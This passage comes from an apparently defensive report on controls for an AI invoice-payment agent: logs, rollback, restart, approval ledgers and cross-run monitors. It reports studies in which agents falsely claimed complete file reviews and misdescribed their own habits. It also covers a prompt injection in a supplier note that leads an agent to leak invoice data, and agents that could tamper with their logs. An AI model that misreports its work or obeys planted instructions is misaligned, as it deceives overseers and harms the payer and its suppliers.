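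*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap, though nobody had pressed it to lie. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

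Models' descriptions of their own habits are also unreliable. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of their answers about how they handle their own mistakes, but their task records showed it 22.9% of the time.

A written chain of reasoning has some of the same weaknesses, since it can differ from the process that produced the answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between models and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. The company could still keep a model's explanation as a lead, in a field labelled "model's statement". For example, if the desk says it took £910 from the second page of the invoice, somebody should check that page.

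### Recovering facts when the log is missing

Many companies will have to investigate without a good log. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure logging directly. The scanner also came from their own group. When they ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, so the number of real vulnerabilities in the six projects is probably lower than 617.

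Their group has also tried to identify which agent wrote what after the log is lost. Their method slightly alters each agent's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the testers removed everything that identified the agents, correct attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

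This method might help show which agent wrote a passage in a report that several agents wrote together. It can't show whether the finance manager approved a payment, because an approval that nobody recorded leaves no trace in the wording. The company also has to install the method before the run it wants to investigate, and if it can plan that far ahead, it can keep a proper log.

### Who may write to, read and delete the log

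An agent that can edit its log can hide what it has done, whether through error or because an attacker is steering it. Surapani and colleagues note that the US standards institute's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems themselves can't tamper with. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, puts the log outside the area the agent can write to and has a separate auditor review it on a schedule. For the invoice agent, the permissions might be:

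| | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier desk and payment role | No | No | No |
| Harness, deciding program and paying program | Submit entries | No | No |
| Logging program | Add entries | Yes | No |
| Finance manager | No | Payments and approvals | No |
| Engineers | No | Technical fields | No |
| Outside auditor | No | The entries under investigation | No |
| Erasure program | A note of each erasure | Dates only | Expired contents |

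Only the logging program adds entries to the file, both for security and to avoid losing records. When Jing let two programs write to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message. With eight programs, 31.32% disappeared.

The paying program should submit a log entry and wait for the logging program to confirm it before sending a payment, then submit another entry when the bank replies. If the machine crashes between the two entries, the log shows a payment that may or may not have gone out, and somebody can ask the bank. The logging program should also record who reads the log. The company would want to know if an employee looked up one supplier's payments every evening, even though the employee may have a good reason.

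### Storage

At 512 bytes each, 1,000 events take about half a megabyte. If each invoice generates ten events, the agent produces 400 events a day and 146,000 a year, or about 75 megabytes a year.

That figure excludes the contents of the emails and forms, which Agent Flight Recorder stores separately. If these add 20,000 bytes per event, the company needs another 2.9 gigabytes a year. A cheap memory stick would hold several years of these records, so storage costs don't justify leaving out refusals or approvals.

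### Privacy

The log's contents are a bigger problem than its size. After a few years it would hold the bank details of every sole trader the company has paid, and whatever people put in their emails. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. A hash chain also makes personal data hard to remove, because deleting an entry breaks the chain.

One remedy is to keep most of the data out of the log. In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, Oswal (2026) sorts the fields of each action into three groups. The log records fields that a rule needs and that identify nobody. If a rule needs only part of an identifying field, the log records only that part, such as the domain of an email address or whether a payee is on the approved list. It leaves out fields that no rule needs, such as the text of an email. Before removing anything, the software takes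 a fingerprint of the full details, so an auditor who later obtains the original can confirm that it matches.

Eight of the 19 fields in Oswal's own set of rules never entered the log in their original form. But simplifying a field is easy to get wrong. An early version was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths, but it left "patient-record-778812" untouched because it recognised numbers only when they stood alone. Oswal fixed this by dropping the last part of the path.

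A fingerprint can also reveal the details it was meant to hide. A UK account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and someone who knew the rest of the payment's details could try them all on an ordinary computer. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the details before taking the fingerprint, provided it stores that value somewhere safer than the log.

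Leaving data out also limits what an auditor can find. If an entry records only "Payee approved: yes", an auditor can check the rule on approved suppliers but can't find every payment to a supplier who later turns out to be a fraudster, unless the company keeps the payees' names elsewhere.

Encryption lets the company keep the full details for a while and then destroy them. The chain covers only fingerprints and decisions, while the contents are kept in a separate encrypted store. *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted contents when their retention period ends and adds an entry recording that it did so. The chain still verifies because none of its fingerprints depended on the encrypted copy.

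Agent Flight Recorder gives every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. However, the software derives the keys for a batch of 100 events from a single batch key. A court that obtained the batch key could read all 100. To make one supplier's entry permanently unreadable, the company would have to destroy the batch key or re-encrypt the other 99 events under new keys. The draft *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends similar measures and acknowledges that confidentiality isn't fully solved.

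The company still has to choose when to erase the contents. If it does so after a year and the stationery firm's bookkeeper calls in the thirteenth month, the log will show that the policy allowed a payment and that nobody has altered the entry, but not what was on the invoice.

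## Undoing an agent's actions and restarting it safely

With a good log, the finance manager can establish that the stationery firm received £819 too much, but this doesn't recover the money. Restoring a saved copy of the agent won't reverse the payment either, so the firm has to return the £819. Other mistakes are easier to undo, and the company should work out in advance which ones.

### Three classes of effect

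*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible. Software can erase a reversible effect by restoring the earlier state. A compensable effect stays, but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. An irreversible effect can't be erased or offset. Standing permissions may cover actions with reversible or compensable effects, but each irreversible action needs fresh approval from a person.

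The invoice agent's mistakes fall into all three:

| Mistake | Class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong line in the agent's own notes | Reversible | Restore the notes |
| A wrong line in the ledger | Compensable | Add a correcting line |
| £910 paid on a £91 invoice | Compensable | Ask the firm for £819, or deduct it from the next bill |
| £640 paid to a fraudster | Usually irreversible | Ask the bank to recall it, without much hope |
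| One supplier's bank details emailed to another | Irreversible | Warn the supplier concerned |

Restoring last night's copy of the ledger would remove the agent's mistakes, but it would also erase every correct line written since, including lines for payments that had already gone out, and the ledger would no longer match the bank. Restoring the copy makes sense only when the whole ledger is damaged, and somebody then has to re-enter the missing payments from the bank statement.

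The third and fourth mistakes come from the same payment tool but differ in who received the money, so giving each tool a class isn't enough. The table of approved suppliers helps with recovery as well as prevention, because the company can probably get back a wrong payment to a firm it deals with every month.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of some of an agent's state. The recovery boundary separates the state that the rollback restores from the state that it leaves unchanged. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the recovery boundaries of five systems: LangGraph and CrewAI, which are toolkits for building agents; Hermes, a general-purpose agent; Cline, a coding agent; and E2B, which supplies sandboxes for agents to work in.

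| System | What a checkpoint contains | When the system saves one |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, steps still to run | After each step of the workflow |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | After each task, by default |
| Hermes | Project files | Before the agent changes a file or runs a command that Hermes recognises as destructive |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands |
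| E2B | The whole sandbox, including memory and running programs | When the developer's code requests it |

After a rollback, LangGraph reruns the later steps, including their tool calls. Hermes restores the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

Restoring too little of an agent's state often leaves it unable to finish its work. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed agents once during each of a series of command-line tasks. When they restored only the conversation, 8% to 13% of the tasks recovered correctly. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% to 42%. Their system, which also restores running programs when a task needs them, recovered every task.

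Saving everything after every turn is slow on a busy machine. When 64 sandboxes each saved a gigabyte of program memory at once, the saves took 47 seconds. But more than three-quarters of the agents' turns changed nothing that a recovery would need. Crab detects those turns and skips saving after them, so tasks with a crash took at most 1.9% longer than tasks without one.

Even E2B's boundary stops at the edge of the sandbox. It doesn't include the bank or the supplier's inbox, and no larger checkpoint would.

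### Holding effects until the whole task passes

The company can still delete an email that is waiting in a queue. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that keeps as much of an agent's work as possible in that condition. It treats a task as one transaction, a set of changes that the system either accepts or discards together:

1. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read but which leaves the real files untouched.
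2. Emails, payments and other outward actions go into an outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the contents and the data they came from.
3. Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together.
4. If they pass, it applies the changes and releases the outbox. If they fail, it discards the changes and cancels the outbox.

Checking the whole set of calls together can catch problems that no single call reveals. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may pass on the key. In the invoice agent's outbox, a check could catch two £900 payments for one £1,800 invoice because both would be listed there.

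Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows that would each end in a forbidden effect unless stopped. Checks modelled on existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before the effect, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk a transaction exposes, so Cordon was likely to score well. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a reviewer approved every risky transaction, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

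Cordon also undid local changes more thoroughly than Git, which many developers would try first. In 15 trials of a failed run, Cordon left no stray changes and the agent could continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. Resetting and cleaning the folder with Git worked in 12 trials but failed in the other three, because Git doesn't ordinarily save the file permissions the task needed.

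Cordon can't recall anything it has released. It also can't hold a message if the agent needs the reply to finish the task, and it covers only tools whose effects it can observe.

Holding payments works well for the invoice agent because it doesn't need replies from suppliers before it moves on to the next invoice. The paying program could keep approved payments in a queue and release them at noon and four o'clock, though suppliers would wait a few hours longer for their money. Before each release, software could compare the whole batch with the purchase orders, and the finance manager could cancel any payment that looked wrong.

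### Compensation

Software can automate compensation when it controls both the original change and the correction. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for databases. A proxy between the agent and the database saves the affected rows before each change and records any rows the agent adds. It saves the rows and makes the change in a single database transaction, so neither can happen without the other. To roll back, Planarian applies the corrections in reverse order and then restores the agent's sandbox.

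When one change builds on another, they need to be undone in reverse order. Suppose an agent changes an invoice's status from "received" to "held", and then from "held" to "approved". Undoing the second change first returns the status to "held", and undoing the first change then returns it to "received". Undoing them in the original order would leave the invoice at "held".

Planarian made system and database tasks take 1% to 3% longer. The prototype handles only SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. That assumption does not hold for the company's ledger. If the finance manager corrects a line at 10:30 and a rollback at 11:00 restores the row to its 10:00 state, her correction is lost.

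Planarian also rejects in advance any request that it can't undo. This rule is sensible for an agent that tidies a database, but an agent whose job is to pay suppliers couldn't work under it, because software can't get £819 back from the stationery firm without the firm's agreement.

Compensation can also cause damage. If the agent crashes during a payment and wrongly concludes that the money went out, it may ask a supplier to refund money the supplier never received. A refund tool would also give the agent a second way to move money out of the account. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore checks a compensating action like any other action with outside effects. The invoice company should do the same and count refunds towards the daily limit.

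### Backups that the agent cannot delete

If the agent destroys the ledger, adding correcting lines won't restore it, so the company needs a backup. The backup is no safer than the data if the same credential gives access to both, as PocketOS discovered.

The ledger's backup program should run on a different machine, under an account that the agent, the harness and the paying program can't use. It should fetch the data with a login that can only read the ledger. If the agent's machine sent the copies instead, it would need a credential for the backup store, and an agent with a command line might find that credential. The store should prevent anyone, including administrators, from deleting or overwriting a copy until a fixed period has passed.

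That period has to be longer than the company takes to notice a problem. The stationery firm's January overpayment was discovered in March. If the company kept backups for only 30 days, every remaining backup would contain the mistake. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default. If it saved one for each invoice, at 40 invoices a day the checkpoints would cover only half a day. Checkpoints like these are for undoing a recent edit, so the company still needs backups.

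Someone should also restore a copy every few months and compare it with the bank statements. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a match between the restored bytes and the saved ones shows that the restoration was faithful, but not that the saved state was valid. A test that compares only bytes would therefore pass a supplier table that was saved with a fraudster's account in it.

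There is little published evidence on how well agents recover from corrupted state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. Only 27 described any rollback mechanism, and none measured how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

### Five ways a restart can fail

After a rollback the agent starts work again, and this is where a company can turn one mistake into two. A system can restore every saved item correctly and still put the agent in a situation that never existed before the crash. Wu, Li and colleagues identify five ways in which this happens:

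| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on | The agent's record that a file is valid comes back, but the crash has reset the file to an unchecked template |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation comes back from after a test, and the code from before the fix that the test covered |
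| External mismatch | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent restores a list of recipients that includes someone who has left the company |
| Unbound replay | The agent repeats a step and gets a different result | A random selection of tests found a defect, but the next selection misses it and the agent releases the software |
| Unrecorded effect | The rollback removes the record of something that really happened | The agent creates a cloud credential, crashes before noting it and creates another, leaving the first active and untracked |

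### A passed check and a reverted file

Wu, Li and colleagues demonstrated the first failure with Hermes. They asked it to remove malicious code from a software project, scan the result and prepare the project for release. Hermes keeps its checkpoints of the files separately from the agent's record of what it has done:

| Event | Project files | Agent's record of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes saves a checkpoint | Malicious | None |
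| The agent removes the code | Clean | None |
| A trusted scanner examines the files | Clean | Passed |
| A later step fails and the user rolls back | Malicious | Passed |
| The agent prepares the release | Malicious | Passed |

The scanner's verdict was correct and Hermes restored the right files, but the verdict now accompanies files that the scanner never examined. In the demonstration, an outsider's instructions led the agent into the failed step, but an accidental failure followed by the same rollback would have had the same result.

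A company can prevent this by storing the verdict with a fingerprint of the files it covers. The release program then recalculates the fingerprint, finds a mismatch and requests another scan. The invoice agent needs the same protection. If the deciding program records that a form matched its purchase order, it should include the form's fingerprint in the record. Otherwise the result could remain after a rollback replaces the form with an earlier, uncorrected version.

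### How often the failures occur

To measure all five failures, Wu, Li and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, or 1,735 runs in total. In each run they restored one checkpoint chosen at random. This table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each failure:

| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
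|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

The failures depend on what each system saves and restores together. E2B copies the whole sandbox at one moment, so it had neither of the first two failures. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state consistently but leave out the files. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore them to a different moment from the conversation. The table doesn't rank the systems' security, because they saved their checkpoints at different points.

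The researchers counted a run as a failure if the affected state could change the task's outcome, which is a low threshold. But they built attacks from 30 of the findings, and all 30 worked.

The last column probably understates the danger for an agent that handles money. Few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects outside the sandbox, whereas the invoice agent makes 40 payments a day. In a separate test with 96 payments, messages and changes to outside resources, the researchers interrupted the agent between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. When the agent acted before recording, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, usually because the restarted agent would repeat the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the record could show an action that had never happened.

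Changing the order only changes whether the company's mistake is to pay a supplier twice or not at all. The log can help avoid both mistakes, because an attempt without a reply from the bank shows that somebody must check the payment before the agent continues.

### A new reference and a used approval

The idempotency key that ScopeGate requires on every call should stop a repeated request from causing a second payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* how an agent can defeat this safeguard by accident. Their agent makes up a reference, sends $500 to Bob and crashes before finishing. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The model then writes the request again with a new reference, and the bank pays Bob another $500.

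In a test of Claude Code's own rollback with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten restored runs produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. An ordinary program would usually repeat its earlier request exactly, but a language model writes the request again, and small rounding differences can change its output even at settings meant to remove randomness.

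For the invoice agent, the paying program should calculate the reference from the supplier and invoice number instead of letting the model write it. A second request for invoice 4471 then carries the same reference however the model words the request. The company should ask the payment service how long it recognises a reference, since the agent may restart days later.

The second problem is why the paying program should keep its own list of used approvals. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the system gives the agent a single-use token. The agent uses the token, and then somebody restores the agent to a checkpoint from just after the approval. The token is back in the agent's state and looks unused. In the experiment, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept its own record of used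 tokens rejected every attempt. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows directly from how each service checks tokens.

An approval tied to an exact action would stop someone from using the token to delete a different customer's data, but the agent could still pay the same invoice twice because both payments match the approval.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called replay-or-fork. A program at the tool boundary records every irreversible call and its result. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the record:

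1. If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the program returns the earlier result without running anything. This is the replay.
2. If the call differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, the program blocks it and shows the earlier record. The agent may continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the work. This is the fork.
3. If the call would use a credential or approval that is already spent, the program warns the agent before the call goes out.

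The ACRFence paper presents a design but no implementation, so nobody knows how often ACRFence's comparisons would be right. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker might mislead the model that makes the comparisons. A payment program can avoid that weakness by comparing invoice, supplier and amount in ordinary code. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), describes its own recovery layer, REMIT, as the same kind of remedy as ACRFence.

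Zheng, Yang and colleagues found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once.

### Counting approvals outside the prompt

Agents often repeat calls even without a rollback. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave models from three families risky actions and then left the outcome uncertain. Over 10,152 runs, the agents requested the same action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply and 24% after a handover or restart.

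Single-use tokens didn't help, because the system issued a new token for each repeated request. Progent didn't help either. Its policies determine whether a call is allowed but not how many times one approval may be used, so it let every repeated request through.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, counts uses in a ledger that the model can't write to. The ledger has one record for each pair of action and confirmation, with the number of times the action may happen. Each permitted use goes through three states:

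1. **Issued.** The approval exists and nobody has used it.
2. **Prepared.** The executing program has claimed the use and has a fixed key for the request. Only one program can claim it.
3. **Committed.** The receiving service has returned a receipt with the same key.

Suppose the finance manager approves £1,450 for invoice 4471. The paying program moves the approval to "prepared", sends the request and crashes. After the restart, the model asks for the payment again. The ledger finds the existing record and returns the same key, the paying program repeats the request with it, and the payment service replies with the result of the first attempt. If b is the number of payments the manager approved, then

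payments made ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

The first inequality holds only if the payment service recognises the key. If it ignores keys, the ledger can prevent a second approval but not a second payment when the program retries. All three inequalities hold only if nobody restores the ledger to an earlier state, because an old copy would show the used approval as unused.

In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the program at different points, CapLease produced no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Its steps averaged 0.92 milliseconds. An ordinary server that stored the same records gave the same protection, so the company needs a durable record and software that recognises when two requests are equivalent, but not CapLease's particular design. A plain comparison of the text missed 13.9% of equivalent requests, and rules written for each tool cut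 that to 0.9%.

A rollback must not reset the agent's daily spending total either. Suppose an agent with a daily limit of £10,000 has paid out £7,000, and a rollback restores that morning's total of zero. The agent can now pay out another £10,000, making £17,000 within 24 hours. *Access Control for Agentic AI* avoids this by reserving each amount against a budget before sending the request. The budget should belong to the company's account, because a separate budget for each task would reset with every restart.

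### Model memory that outlives a rollback

If a harness rolls back a conversation by deleting part of it but keeps using the old key-value cache, the deleted text can still influence the model. The cache stores intermediate values that the server calculates for each token, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at the next step.

Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this on seven open models in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. The agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. It first read text that named a different recipient, which the harness rejected and removed from the conversation. When the harness kept the old cache, the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained that recipient's name. When the harness rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation, the agent made no such mistakes.

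Two models followed the deleted text in all nine of their cases, and three never did. The problem also appeared with LangGraph's rollback feature, in 25 of 45 cases on five models. LangGraph restored the conversation correctly, but it doesn't manage the server's cache. Adding an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the 25 cases to 14.

Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the deleted text, and restoring a copy saved at that point all fixed the problem every time in the tests. These repairs affect only one session, so they don't slow down other users. The problem arises only when an application keeps using one session's cache. Some servers, such as vLLM, aren't affected because they reuse stored values only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers manage their hidden caches. A company that uses such a provider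 should open a new session after every rollback and ask the provider whether anything carries over.

### Restarting the invoice agent after a crash

Suppose the paying program sends £1,450 for invoice 4471 at 11:02, and the machine crashes before the bank's reply arrives. The log has an entry for the attempt but none for the result. The supplier hasn't received a receipt. If the harness restarts automatically from a checkpoint made at 11:00, the agent will see the invoice as approved but unpaid.

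The company should turn off automatic restarts for this agent and have an engineer and the finance manager follow a list:

1. **Keep the money shut off.** Make the payment service refuse the agent's credential, and stop any background programs or scheduled jobs that survived the crash.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the agent's current files, conversation and notes before restoring anything. Leave the log, the approval ledger and the running total as they are, since an older copy of any of them would be wrong.
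3. **Find out what happened to the payment.** List every attempt in the log without a result, and ask the bank about each one by its reference.
4. **Choose the checkpoint.** Restore the conversation, notes and files from the same moment, at the boundary of a finished step. *DART* (2026) restarts agents by default only from the beginning of a subtask or from a point where a reviewed rule confirms that part of the work is complete. If the crash followed a hostile email, go back to a checkpoint from before the agent read it.
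5. **Check what the restored state takes for granted.** Compare the supplier table, the policy version and the expiry time of each approval with their current values. Look for words such as "now" and "current" in the notes, because their meaning has changed. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 references of this kind in their runs. "Approved at 10:05 on 3 March" would still be right after a restart.
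6. **Start a new model session.** Load the standing rules again, and add a short account of the crash taken from the log and the bank's answers, so that the agent knows what has already happened.
7. **Deal with the receipt.** Search the sent mail for invoice 4471. If the payment went through and there is no receipt, have the supplier desk send one. The mail service may not recognise a repeated message, so the search has to come first.
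8. **Test the checks, then restore access.** Send a payment that the payment service must refuse, using the test account. Once the refusal appears in the log, turn the credential back on and record who authorised the restart.

The bank's answer in the third step determines what happens to invoice 4471:

| Bank's answer | What to do |
|---|---|
| Paid | Mark the approval as used, add the ledger line if it is missing, and go on to the receipt |
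| Rejected, or cancelled for good | Try again with the same reference if the approval is still valid, or get a new approval |
| Pending, or no record | Hold the invoice and ask again later |

People are most likely to get the last row wrong. "No record" at 11:10 may only mean that the request is still on its way. *ADF-EA* (2026), which covers agents that control physical devices, allows a retry only when there is good evidence that the first attempt had no effect. An unknown result justifies checking again or stopping. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* makes an exception when the receiving service guarantees that a second request with the same key can't produce a second effect. If the company's payment service guarantees this, the company can safely repeat the request with the same key immediately.

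Without the guarantee, somebody has to decide how long to wait. The company might check with the bank every 15 minutes until the approval expires at 14:05, then pass the invoice to the finance manager. She can phone the bank and have it cancel the first request before she approves another payment. Meanwhile, the agent can go back to the other invoices, as long as the £1,450 still counts towards its daily limit.

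## Testing what each control loses when another fails

The company needed the log, the approval ledger and the payment service, as well as a checkpoint, to restart the invoice agent safely. All six controls depend on others in this way, so a single breakdown can disable three of them even if each has passed its own test.

| Control | What it needs from the others | What goes wrong without that | A test on a copy of the system |
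|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | A running total that no restart resets, and a check that sees every payment | The £10,000 daily limit becomes £10,000 per restart | Pay out £9,000, restore the morning's checkpoint, then request £2,000 |
| Proposal and execution kept apart | A bank credential that the model can't reach, and a record of used approvals | The agent pays without proposing, or spends one approval twice | Switch off the record of used approvals, then send one approved payment twice under different references |
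| Checks that can't be bypassed | Tight limits on credentials, and a log of every refusal | A forgotten credential opens a way round the check | Leave a spare credential on the agent's machine and request £50,000 with it |
| Separate roles | One login per role, and memory that keeps the source of each claim | The supplier desk can do whatever the payment role can | Give both roles one login, make a bad payment from one of them, and ask a colleague which it was |
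| Audit log | Checks that every action passes through, and a name for each role | A payment that avoids the checks leaves no entry | Pay £10 from a scheduled script, then compare the log with the account statement |
| Rollback | A list of outside effects, approvals that stay used, and backups the agent can't reach | The restarted agent pays again for work it has already done | Pay an invoice, restore the checkpoint from before the payment, let the agent carry on, and count the payments |

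Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write this kind of dependence as a condition. Each control makes some assumptions A and, if they hold, gives a guarantee G. A second control can safely follow a first if

Γ ∧ G₁ ⊨ A₂

where Γ stands for known facts about the surroundings. In words, those facts and the first control's guarantee must together imply everything that the second control assumes. The approval screen guarantees that the finance manager approved £1,450 for supplier 118. The paying program assumes that the payment it is about to send is the one she approved. If a faulty harness can change the amount in between, both controls work as designed and the company still pays the wrong sum. That is why the paying program has to compare every detail.

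### The main links

The £10,000 limit applies to total payments over the last 24 hours, so enforcing it depends on an accurate list of those payments. Other useful rules need even more history and can't be checked from the payment alone. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy language for agents, gives the example of an agent that may send money only to people who have paid the user in the past week, and only in amounts that appear in that week's transactions.

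When the history is missing, the rule usually turns into a crude ban, as it did in the logs without approvals that Kekatos and colleagues replayed. The warnings in that study also left little time to act. A rule fired before the harmful call in 52.4% of all successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the rest. Early warnings typically came one tool call ahead.

The log, in turn, depends on the checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that rules covering several calls hold only for the calls that the monitor observes. A payment from a leftover script bypasses the check and is missing from both the log and the running total, so the agent can still pay out another £10,000 that day. After a crash, the payment will also be missing from the list of payments to recover.

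Rollback needs that list because the company can't ask for £819 back if it doesn't know it overpaid. It also needs a record of which approvals have been used, so that they can't be used again. A checkpoint saved before the payment contains neither the list nor the record that the payment's approval was used.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A permission check without a history of earlier actions can also approve every step of a workflow that the company has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The message is forbidden only because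 of the file's origin, since the tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

Their monitor keeps a record of which files came from which data and compares each action's combined effect with the user's original restriction. They tested it with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With the monitor off, the Llama agent carried out forbidden effects in 52 of 120 attacked runs. With it on, the number fell to 6, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. Then they removed parts of the monitor one at a time:

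| Monitor | Combined violations detected, of 80 | Forbidden effects carried out, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 6 |
| Without the links between files and their sources | 48 | 18 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 27 |
| Without the running record of earlier steps | 16 | 31 |
| With part of the event record missing | 51 | 8 |

In the last row, few bad effects get through, but only because the monitor returns "unknown" when the record has gaps and the software then blocks the action. This also blocks harmless work, so the agent completes only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. A company with gaps in its log would see this as a rise in refusals, and its staff would be tempted to loosen the limits instead of repairing the log.

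Other experiments had similar results. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), removing the rules that connect a source of data with its destination left decisions about single calls correct but caused errors on combinations of calls. A developer's pilot of 24 runs used simulated email, server, code-hosting and payment services, with four attacks and four similar but legitimate tasks. All four attacks reached a forbidden result when the software simply forwarded the agent's calls, and three did when it judged each call separately. The model abandoned the fourth on its own, so the check did not stop it. The software stopped all four attacks when it judged the state each action would lead to, given everything before it. The legitimate tasks finished in every run. Four attacks written by the system's own developer are weak evidence about other attacks, but the larger tests had consistent results.

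Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested two checks on an agent that could share some calendar details, up to a total limit. Without a check, the model Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the stated purpose reduced that number only to 20, which is no real improvement. Adding up what the agent had already shared reduced it to zero and blocked nothing legitimate in 120 control runs. Gemma-4 never went over the limit, so how much this control matters depends on the model.

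The finance manager also needs the log when deciding whether to approve a request. In a second study, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the restriction and a full log approved 32.5%, and took a median of 39 seconds instead of 16. When the screen presented the same facts as a single statement of the consequence, the rate was 24.2%, although the further drop could be due to chance. An approval screen that can't access the log therefore leaves the manager with the short description, which was much the least effective version.

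### Violations that no single run reveals

Some rules can only be checked by comparing runs. Suppose an agent may use due dates to decide which invoice to pay first, but must not favour suppliers who write flattering emails. If two invoices fall due on the same day and the agent pays the flattering supplier first, nothing in that run looks wrong, since one of the two had to be first. To find out whether the flattery affected the order, the company would have to run the same batch again without it and see whether the order changes.

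Pandey and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that sees one run at a time. The rule requires two runs to have the same outcome if they match on everything that is allowed to influence it. Any single run satisfies the rule on its own, because it always matches itself. A monitor that raises no false alarms therefore can't detect any violation of the rule, however capable the model inside it.

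Results from nine language models were largely consistent with the proof. The models reviewed a scheduling assistant that offered a different time slot when a busy period was a confidential interview. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three. When shown both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time, and the other did so in 17 of 30 trials.

The company can avoid some of this by controlling what the agent sees. The payment role receives a form with no free text, so a flattering email can't influence the order in which it pays. The company can test the supplier desk's decisions by occasionally running the same batch twice with one irrelevant detail changed.

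### Faults planted in 240 runs

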